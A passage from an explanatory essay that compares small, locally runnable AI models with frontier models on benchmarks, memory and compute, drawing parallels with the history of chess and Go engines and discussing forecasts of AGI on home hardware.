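Developers can make up some of the difference by training the small model for longer. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text. A model half the size trained on twice the text therefore takes about the same computation to train, but only half as much per token to run. Google's Gemma models improved greatly with little change in size. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives Gemma 3, released in March 2025 with up to 27 billion weights, 10 points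 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Gemma 4 31B scored 32 a year later. Neither model wrote out its reasoning first. Longer training doesn't explain all of this gain, since developers also improve their data and methods between versions.

Small models remain weakest at recalling facts. Qwen3.5 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 42 on the same index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. But on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, it scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. The 397-billion-weight model in the Qwen3.5 family scored −30.

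In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, much as Stockfish's network learned from Leela's scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to retrain a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. According to figures collected by the research organisation Epoch AI, the Qwen model's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, rose from 47% in September 2024 to 62% in January 2025. Its score on the broader MMLU-Pro rose only from 70% to 74%. The retrained model was no larger, but each answer took more computation because the model now wrote out long chains of reasoning. Distillation also requires someone to train the large model first.

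Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and rounding them to about 4 bits cuts their size by nearly three quarters. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports that a rounded version of Qwen3.5 9B needed 6.9 gigabytes on an iPhone 17 Pro. At 16 bits, its weights alone would take 18 gigabytes. Rounding introduces errors, and Epoch AI warns that going well below 4 bits tends to reduce quality significantly.

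A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and a small additional network chooses which experts to use for each token. Qwen3.5 35B A3B uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights per token, a ninth as many as Qwen3.5 27B, which uses all of its weights. It scored 37 on the Intelligence Index, five points less than the 27B model. The design reduces computation but not memory use, because the device still has to store every expert.

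### How long a consumer GPU takes to catch up

For its 2025 estimate, Epoch AI compared the best downloadable models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any size. The card was Nvidia's RTX 4090 at first and later the RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. Assuming 4-bit weights and room for about 8,000 tokens of text, Epoch AI set the model size limit at 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090.

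For each test, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record scores of the small models over time and another to those of the strongest models. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines:

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
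| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' choices between pairs of answers, converted to Elo ratings | 12.4 months |

For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a Korean model from July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

Three of the four results overlap because the index includes two of the other tests. LM Arena, which relies on users' preferences instead of fixed questions, gives the longest lag. On that measure the small models were catching up, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the strongest models. Some of the small models' gain came from hardware, because the newer card could hold larger models.

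The estimate also depends on how much text a model writes. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and storing the working data for them would take about 15 gibibytes of the RTX 5090's memory. By Epoch AI's formula, this would reduce the card's limit from 40 billion weights to about 25 billion, which is too low for many of the models in the comparison. The scores may also come from versions with unrounded weights, which wouldn't fit on the card.

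None of the studies listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November 2026 repeats this measurement, but other data from 2026 allow a rough check. Artificial Analysis published its comparison of Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 in April, eight months after GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 also had higher reasoning settings, so Qwen may not have matched GPT-5's best performance.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a longer lag. It puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the method estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Benchmarks take the place of opponents in an Elo calculation, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one.

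On this index, Epoch AI gives the hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B A3B, released in February 2026, a score of 144.9. That is about the same as the 144.6 it gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the strongest models eleven months earlier, in March 2025. The uncertainty range for the Qwen model is 141 to 151, which includes GPT-5's score, so the true lag could be several months shorter or longer. Together, these comparisons are consistent with Epoch AI's original figure of 6 to 12 months.

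### What phones and home computers could run in 2026

GPQA Diamond provides scores for small models in 2026 and for leading models one and two years before. For the small models, the dates are those of the published tests:

| Model | Date | Smallest suitable device | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Data-centre hardware | 54% |
| o1-mini, high setting | September 2024 | Data-centre hardware | 62% |
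| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Data-centre hardware | 85% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | April 2026 | One consumer GPU | 86% |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | August 2026 | Phone | 67% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | August 2026 | Phone | 79% |

On this test, a model running on a phone in August 2026 could beat the best models from two years earlier but not those from one year earlier. A model running on a consumer GPU could roughly match the best models from one year earlier. The test favours small models because its multiple-choice science questions require reasoning but only a short final answer.

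A good score doesn't mean that a phone can give the answer quickly. Artificial Analysis averaged five tests of instruction following, tool use, knowledge and reasoning. It also calculated how each model would score if it could write for only one minute per answer on an iPhone 17 Pro:

| Model | Average score | Score with one minute per answer | Time for a short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 | 8.0 seconds |
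| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 | 21.4 seconds |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 61 | 14 | More than 25 seconds |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 47 | 5.7 seconds |

Nanbeige4.2-3B writes only 14 tokens per second on the phone, or about 850 in a minute, so it usually reaches the one-minute limit before it finishes reasoning. LFM2.5-8B-A1B performs best of the group under that limit because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a billion weights per token. Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, developed and ran the speed tests. Artificial Analysis checked the method and ran the tests of answer quality itself.

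By November 2026, newer small models had made further progress. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which estimates general capability with a statistical method similar to Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks Nanbeige4.3-33B first at 306, followed by Qwen3.8 27B at 303. Both fit on an RTX 5090 with 4-bit weights. Among models with up to 4 billion weights, K2 Horizon 3.7B leads at 242, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*.

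These scores allow an indirect comparison with GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. K2 Horizon 7B has 263 points and Gemma 4 31B has 254. In April, Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting on the Intelligence Index. If the two indexes rank models similarly, K2 Horizon 7B reached that level about 15 months after GPT-5's release. Its 4-bit weights take up about 4 gigabytes, so it should fit on a recent phone. The comparison is weak, because the indexes may use different tests and matching GPT-5's average score doesn't mean matching it on every task.

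Small models have also nearly caught up with much larger ones. Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Qwen scored one point below two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights.

The AI models that run on a laptop can improve without better hardware. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best models that fit on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory in May 2024 and May 2026. That was the most memory available in either year. The best model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months and compares it with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The two rates aren't comparable, because twice the score doesn't mean twice the ability. The 2026 model also fits only if its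 weights are rounded to about two bits each, so if its score comes from the unrounded model, the laptop version is probably weaker.

### Other measures of how fast AI spreads

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This lag is a poor guide to what people can run at home, because open-weight models may be far too large for a home computer. At 4 bits per weight, the 1.7-trillion-weight model in Willison's comparison would take up about 920 gigabytes, the memory of 29 RTX 5090 cards.

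Even the four-month figure depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI repeatedly recalculated the scores from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must instead have the higher best estimate, the lag rises to six months. For cybersecurity tasks, Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months.

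The computation needed to train a model to a given level is also falling. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of about six each year, whereas earlier work suggested about three. The newer estimate ranges from 1 (no saving) to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has estimated a factor of 16 to 60.

A model that takes less computation to train isn't necessarily smaller. A developer could achieve the reduction by training a model of the same size on a sixth as much text, and it would need as much memory as before. Training computation also excludes the computation used for long reasoning, which can move work from training to use, as search does in a game program.

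For small devices, a more relevant measure is the number of weights a model needs to reach a given score. Some researchers call the decline in this number the "densing law". In Epoch AI's data, a 32-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 scored 62% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro. Four months later, an 8-billion-weight model distilled from a newer R1 scored 61% and 74% on the same tests. One pair of models can't establish that models shrink fourfold every four months, a rate that would make them 64 times smaller after a year. The second model also benefited from a newer teacher model.

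Prices reflect competition between companies as well as technical progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold over about two years, with large differences between tasks.

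When the price per token falls, the cost of a finished task falls by less if answers also get longer. Epoch AI found that the average length of answers from reasoning models was growing about fivefold a year. If tokens became ten times cheaper while answers became five times longer, an answer would cost half as much as before. In the April 2026 comparison, Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with 39 million for Gemma 4 31B. At the same price per token, Qwen's output would cost 2.5 times as much for a score only three points higher.

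The text a model reads can cost more than the text it writes, because in multi-step work a model often has to reread its instructions and earlier results at every step. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model read 9.87 billion tokens and wrote 128 million during the tests. At the listed prices of $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, the output cost about $384. The input would cost $4,935, or $987 if all of it qualified for the 80% discount on text the provider has already processed. The average cost was $3.53 per task.

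### Do benchmarks flatter small models?

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, either deliberately or by training it on text that contains the questions. Epoch AI says small open models are more likely to be tuned this way, so their real lag may be longer than its tests suggest.

*How far behind are open models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, tests this for open models of any size. It measures how long it took an open model to match a closed model's score on each of 17 benchmarks. In spring 2026 the gap was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not freely available. If the lag of models that run on a single GPU grew by the same ratio, their 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond would be about 13 months on private questions.

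Private tests could also make the gap look larger than it is. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and errors in a company's setup can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, a private benchmark, and this access may have raised its models' scores.

Results on unfamiliar tasks vary widely. The newsletter Interconnects AI says that open-weight models are very far behind on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, but unexpectedly strong on many other benchmarks. In use, however, they handle long texts less well, and users have to restart them more often during multi-step work.

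Models with around 30 billion weights don't always fall further behind on long tasks. On Terminal-Bench Hard, where a model completes computer tasks by typing commands, Gemma 4 31B scored 36% and GPT-5 at its low setting scored 27%. On an index of multi-step tasks, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 46. These models match GPT-5's average score partly because their better results on such tasks make up for their poor factual recall.

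Phone-sized models do much worse than larger ones. Artificial Analysis left long multi-step tests out of its phone benchmark because small models rarely finish them and score close to zero. Its phone scores therefore cover only shorter tasks.

METR, a research organisation, independently estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. A commenter on the LessWrong article cites METR's November 2025 result of 58 minutes for Kimi K2, an open model too large for a phone or a single consumer GPU. That is about the same as the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier.

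Scores on current tests can't be compared directly with older ones. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026 but 20 on a later version. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, including office work, programming and scientific tasks carried out in a terminal. Harder tests also lower the scores of larger models, so the drop doesn't show that Qwen3.8 27B fell further behind. The tasks are long, averaging 28.8 minutes each for this model on hosted hardware at 64 tokens per second. A home computer running at half that speed would take twice as long to generate the same text.

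## Whether general AI will follow the path of board games

Small general models trail the leading ones by months on common tests, but the tests cover only part of what people want from general AI. Chess, Go and poker have a longer record. In all three, once a program had reached a high level, better algorithms greatly reduced the computation needed to play at that level. The reduction was about tenfold in Go within two years and has been far larger in chess since Deep Blue.

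If general AI follows the same path, the first system to match an expert at a given kind of intellectual work may need a data centre, but a home computer will do that work some years later. Most of the reduction in computing power needed would come from better software, so it could continue even if chips stopped improving.

### Who has drawn the inference

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke predicts from his chess experiments that future algorithms will make 100 to 1,000 times better use of today's hardware. His concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work of all kinds at about human level. If AGI took enormous computation to build but little to run, many existing computers could run it as soon as it existed.

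Hippke had no evidence from outside chess and asked for similar tests on problems such as voice and image recognition. He also wrote that no algorithm would let an Atari drive a car, and that the computers people already owned would be of little use if AGI depended on a new kind of chip.

In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995. He added that coming close might take a hundred or a thousand years. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a processor from 1982. Ngo cited a 44-fold improvement in efficiency over seven years. Yudkowsky replied that making one algorithm more efficient often gains much less than switching to a different one.

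He gave no calculation, and people have since repeated the claim without its time scale. For example, the forum post *is it possible to prevent agi* cites it as an estimate that a 1995 home computer can run AGI and concludes that suitable computers are already everywhere.

Steve Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, offers a calculation in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, after a few years of work on efficiency. His starting point is the brain:

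- signals passing through synapses: 10^13 to 10^14 per second
- computation per signal: about one operation
- total: at most about 10^14 operations per second

Byrnes thinks the true requirement could be perhaps 100 times lower, because a program can carry out the brain's method without imitating its cells. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 operations per second, 3,000 times his figure. Byrnes doesn't base his argument on board games, but he assumes that someone will discover the algorithm, and he is confident that this will take important new ideas.

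### Exact rules and unlimited practice

Game programs can practise as much as their developers can afford, because a computer applies the rules without error and every game ends with a definite result. Few other kinds of work can be simulated so cheaply. Yudkowsky raised this problem for molecular engineering, where real tests are expensive and accurate simulation costs far more. Ngo suggested training another AI to supply the missing simulations, but Yudkowsky answered that that AI would need the same missing data.

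Code and mathematics are more like games because a computer can verify the results, either by running a program against tests or by checking a formal proof line by line. A model can therefore attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that pass. In 2021 Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like Go, where a large amount of fairly shallow computation is enough. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science, but pointed out that computers had mastered Go and not mathematics. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes the saturation of reasoning benchmarks as widely reported, so Ngo's prediction looks good so far.

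Even where answers can be checked automatically, as in programming and mathematics, the check provides less than a game does. A faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a proof checker doesn't identify which theorems are worth proving. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, whereas a model learning mathematics needs a supply of problems at the right difficulty. Business plans and history lessons have no comparable automatic check.

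This objection applies more to reaching a new level of ability than to moving an existing ability to a smaller device. Once a large model can do a task, developers can distil it into a small model without a simulator, although the small model will also learn the large one's mistakes.

### How many facts fit in a network

A general model needs a great deal of knowledge about the world that a chess engine can do without. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a network can store in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated biographies of invented people, each with six randomly chosen attributes such as a birth date and an employer. Because they knew how many options each attribute had, they could calculate how many bits of information the biographies contained and how many of those a model had learned.

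Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per weight if they had seen each fact 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit if they had seen it 100 times. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites another estimate, about 3.6 bits. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

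A model small enough for a phone could therefore hold a lot of general knowledge in principle, but training on ordinary text uses that capacity poorly. When seven eighths of the text was useless, models that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained on useful text alone. When a special token marked the useful passages, much as a website's name might mark its pages, models stored half as much.

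Rounding the weights also costs knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss at 8 bits per weight, but at 4 bits the capacity fell to 0.7 bits. Their figures imply the following amounts per gigabyte of memory:

| Bits used to store each weight | Weights per gigabyte | Knowledge per weight | Knowledge per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 billion | 2 bits | 1.0 billion bits |
| 8 | 1 billion | 2 bits | 2.0 billion bits |
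| 4 | 2 billion | 0.7 bits | 1.4 billion bits |

In the same amount of phone memory, a model with 8-bit weights would therefore store more facts than one with twice as many 4-bit weights. Developers usually choose 4 bits because the larger model does better on tests that depend less on recall. The figures come from one method of rounding weights after training, and newer methods may lose less information.

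Common measures of quality can miss this loss. *Linger and Lose* (2026) tested models whose weights can take only three values. Larger ones retained a smaller share of the knowledge held by 16-bit models of the same size, yet their average prediction error was only slightly higher. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models with heavily rounded weights could still write rare words they could no longer define.

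Better training has made models more capable for their size, but it may not have helped them store more facts. Li tested this with 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. He chose facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. For example, reasoning may narrow a university's founding date to the last 500 years, but storing the exact year still takes about 9 bits.

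Across 100 open models released at different times, Li found almost no improvement in factual recall for a given size. If recall had followed the "densing law", accuracy would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was 1.6 points, and the margin of error included zero. Li's question set may exaggerate the importance of size, because he dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. But the result is consistent with other evidence that small models that otherwise match GPT-5 recall facts poorly.

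A small model can look up facts instead of storing them. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that models of ordinary size can't realistically memorise all public facts and need outside sources. According to Li, it estimates that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or 27 gigabytes at six bytes a word. That is too much for a phone's working memory but fits easily in the storage of many phones.

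Looking things up takes time, and a model needs enough stored knowledge to identify what is missing. A doctor who has never heard of a disease won't search for its name. Nobody has established how much knowledge a model's weights must hold for it to reason well about a subject, and the amount probably varies between subjects.

### The memory needed for a large model

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. With 4-bit weights, half a byte each:

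- memory to store the model: 1.05 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 525 gigabytes
- data to read for each token: 49 billion × 0.5 bytes = 24.5 gigabytes

An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone would take 17 of these cards. The 9-billion-weight Qwen model that Artificial Analysis tested on an iPhone needed 6.9 gigabytes, about 1/76 as much as those weights.

If the weights did fit, the graphics card would be fast enough. It can read about 1,800 gigabytes a second from its memory, enough to generate about 73 tokens a second. A phone would be much slower. Nanbeige4.2-3B generated 14 tokens a second on the iPhone, which implies reading roughly 21 gigabytes a second if its weights were also stored in 4 bits. At that speed, Mistral Large 4 would take more than a second per token.

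A user could keep the weights on a home computer's solid-state drive and read only the ones needed for each token. Good drives can read 7 gigabytes a second. At that speed, each token would take 3.5 seconds and an answer of 850 tokens would take about 50 minutes. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would shorten this.

The weights that a mixture-of-experts model doesn't use for a given token still store knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model using only 8.8% of its weights at a time could store almost as much knowledge as an ordinary model of the same total size. In Li's tests, the total number of weights predicted factual recall better than the number used per token.

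Memory has rarely limited game programs in this way. The main layer of Stockfish 12's network takes up about 21 megabytes, and KataGo's largest networks take up less than a gigabyte. Their developers could cut computation heavily without having to cut memory use much. This is the most important difference between the games and general AI, because a model that doesn't fit in memory may be unusable, while a slow processor only makes a program slower.

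However, people don't need that particular model on a phone if a smaller one can do the same work, and small models have repeatedly matched the test scores of much larger ones within a year or so. Nobody knows how small a model can be and still do the same work. Byrnes estimates that a human brain holds no more than 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. A network that stores 2 bits per weight, as Allen-Zhu and Li's did, would need 50 billion weights to hold that much. At 8 bits per weight, those would take up 50 gigabytes, but the RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes concludes that one such card would probably be enough for AGI, but this can be true only if the network stores knowledge more compactly than Allen-Zhu and Li's, the brain holds less than his upper limit, or the AGI looks up much of the information instead of storing it.

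The same problem is more extreme for Yudkowsky's older machines. Byrnes points out that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he doubts that this can hold enough knowledge for human-level work in a complicated world.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Developers may also have overestimated how much small projects benefit from better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from the published results of hundreds of models that algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by training small networks with and without individual improvements and measuring how much computation each one saved.

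At small scale, all the tested improvements together cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding estimates from other research for better data, mixture-of-experts designs and ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

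Extending this trend to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a 2023 scale, gives:

| Change | Estimated saving in training computation |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

If that is right, algorithms have helped small developers far less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms brought perhaps a 20-fold gain over the decade at 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware.

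The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, so the extrapolation is long and a small error in the trend would change the result greatly. The earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for improvements whose benefit grows with scale and found that they contributed little, although it relied on published results instead of controlled experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they kept building larger systems. With a fixed budget, they might have found more improvements for small systems. Chess programmers also wrote for the machines they had, and many of their methods still helped a great deal on slow computers.

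For phones and home computers, it matters more that a small model can be trained with a large amount of computation. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training a 4-billion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 37 times the amount in the table. A company that can afford this can use the algorithms that work best at large scale and still produce a model for a phone. Such a model benefits less from the computation than a larger one would, but the short lags on a consumer GPU show that the method works well enough to keep small models close behind. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues therefore give more reason to doubt that small companies can train leading models than that individuals can run good ones.

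### Power and specialised chips

Until the mid-2000s, the power a transistor used fell almost in proportion to its size. Gains in efficiency have been smaller since then, which is a particular problem for phones.

Specialised chips have made up for some of this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research showing that the computation a dollar buys on the GPUs used for machine learning doubled about every two years. Hardware support for shorter number formats gave a further gain of up to tenfold. These figures are for cost, not power, but shorter numbers also take less energy to move and multiply.

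Chip designers can't repeat that step many times. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers takes only three halvings, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that the last halving loses knowledge. Specialisation also carries the risk that ended the line of chess chips, since a chip designed for one kind of network may work badly for the next.

The history of games gives some reason to expect progress even if chips improve more slowly, because the computing power needed for Go and poker fell too quickly for better chips to explain most of the drop.

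### Chess as a test of generality

A general model can play chess by writing its moves as text, so the computation it uses can be compared with that of a specialised engine. Mistral Large 4 does about 49 billion multiplications per token. Stockfish 12's network could evaluate about 2.6 million positions with that much arithmetic, not counting the engine's other work. That is more than 25 times as many positions as Stockfish needed per move to match the best humans in the amateur experiment with capped searches.

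If the general model reasons for 20,000 tokens before it moves, it uses enough arithmetic to evaluate 53 billion positions, more than twice as many as Deep Blue examined in three minutes. At $3 per million tokens, the listed price of the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B, each move would cost 6 cents and a 40-move game $2.40, while Stockfish runs on a phone the player already owns.

However well a general model plays chess, it needs far more computation than a chess engine. It should be large enough to play well, since the chess-only transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained had 270 million weights, less than 1% of the number Mistral Large 4 uses per token. But chess engines came to need so little computation partly because their developers removed everything that wasn't useful for chess. A general model can't shrink in the same way without losing its generality.

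A small model that recognises a chess question and runs Stockfish on the same phone will, however, give better answers than a large model that tries to work out the moves in text. The same applies to arithmetic and other tasks with good specialised programs. A phone could therefore handle many tasks well without a network that is good at each of them, but this doesn't help with tasks for which nobody has written a program.

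The small amount of compute that chess needs is also a poor guide to the minimum for harder work. Byrnes quotes Christiano as saying that superhuman chess takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. People had wrongly assumed that chess used most of a player's intelligence. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the human brain, but that nobody knows how much better. Scientific work might also turn out to need little compute, or chess might have been easy in a way that science is not.

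The sixty-year record of chess may also make steady improvement look more typical than it is. Researchers study chess because it has a long history and a consistent measure of strength. A problem that one discovery solved within a year, or on which nobody made progress, would leave no long record of improvement to study.

### A fixed champion and a moving frontier

Even if small devices gain abilities as quickly as they did in games, they may not catch up with the largest systems. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model of training costs, in which more money buys more computation and more computation improves performance. When chips or algorithms improve, an "access effect" lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and a "performance effect" raises the performance that any budget can achieve, including the largest.

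Suppose training a model with a certain capability costs $100 million, and training efficiency triples each year. After a little more than four years, a company with $1 million can afford to train a model with the same capability. But a leading company that still spends $100 million can then do training that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so it can build a better model.

Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But investment by AI companies rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest ones. These companies also increasingly keep their best methods secret, and both trends widen their lead.

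The model describes training, but a phone only has to run the trained system. If a large company publishes an AI system's weights, others get its abilities without paying for the training and are then limited by the memory and speed of their devices. The two effects still apply, because better algorithms let a phone do what once needed a server and also let the server do more.

Smaller developers can catch up when performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget would improve accuracy very little. Beating humans at chess has a similar ceiling, because the world champion's rating has hardly changed in decades. Once an engine on a phone has passed that rating, a stronger engine on a supercomputer makes no difference to a human opponent or to someone trying to cheat. Matches between engines have no such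 limit, and the better program still wins.

General AI will be used for some tasks where a model only has to be good enough and others where it has to beat a competitor. Models that transcribe speech or draft routine letters may soon be good enough, and phones can catch up to that level. In trading or a lawsuit, the result depends on being better than the other side, so the largest systems may keep their advantage however good the small ones become.

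The distinction also affects how dangerous widespread access might be. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to discover dangerous capabilities first, which would give them time to prepare defences, such as finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They concede that some fields favour the attacker, and that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

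Byrnes is less optimistic about the head start. Designing a pandemic takes a fixed level of ability, so a small system that reaches it is dangerous even if far better systems exist. He doubts that the owners of the better systems would reliably use them for protection, because capable institutions already fail to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.
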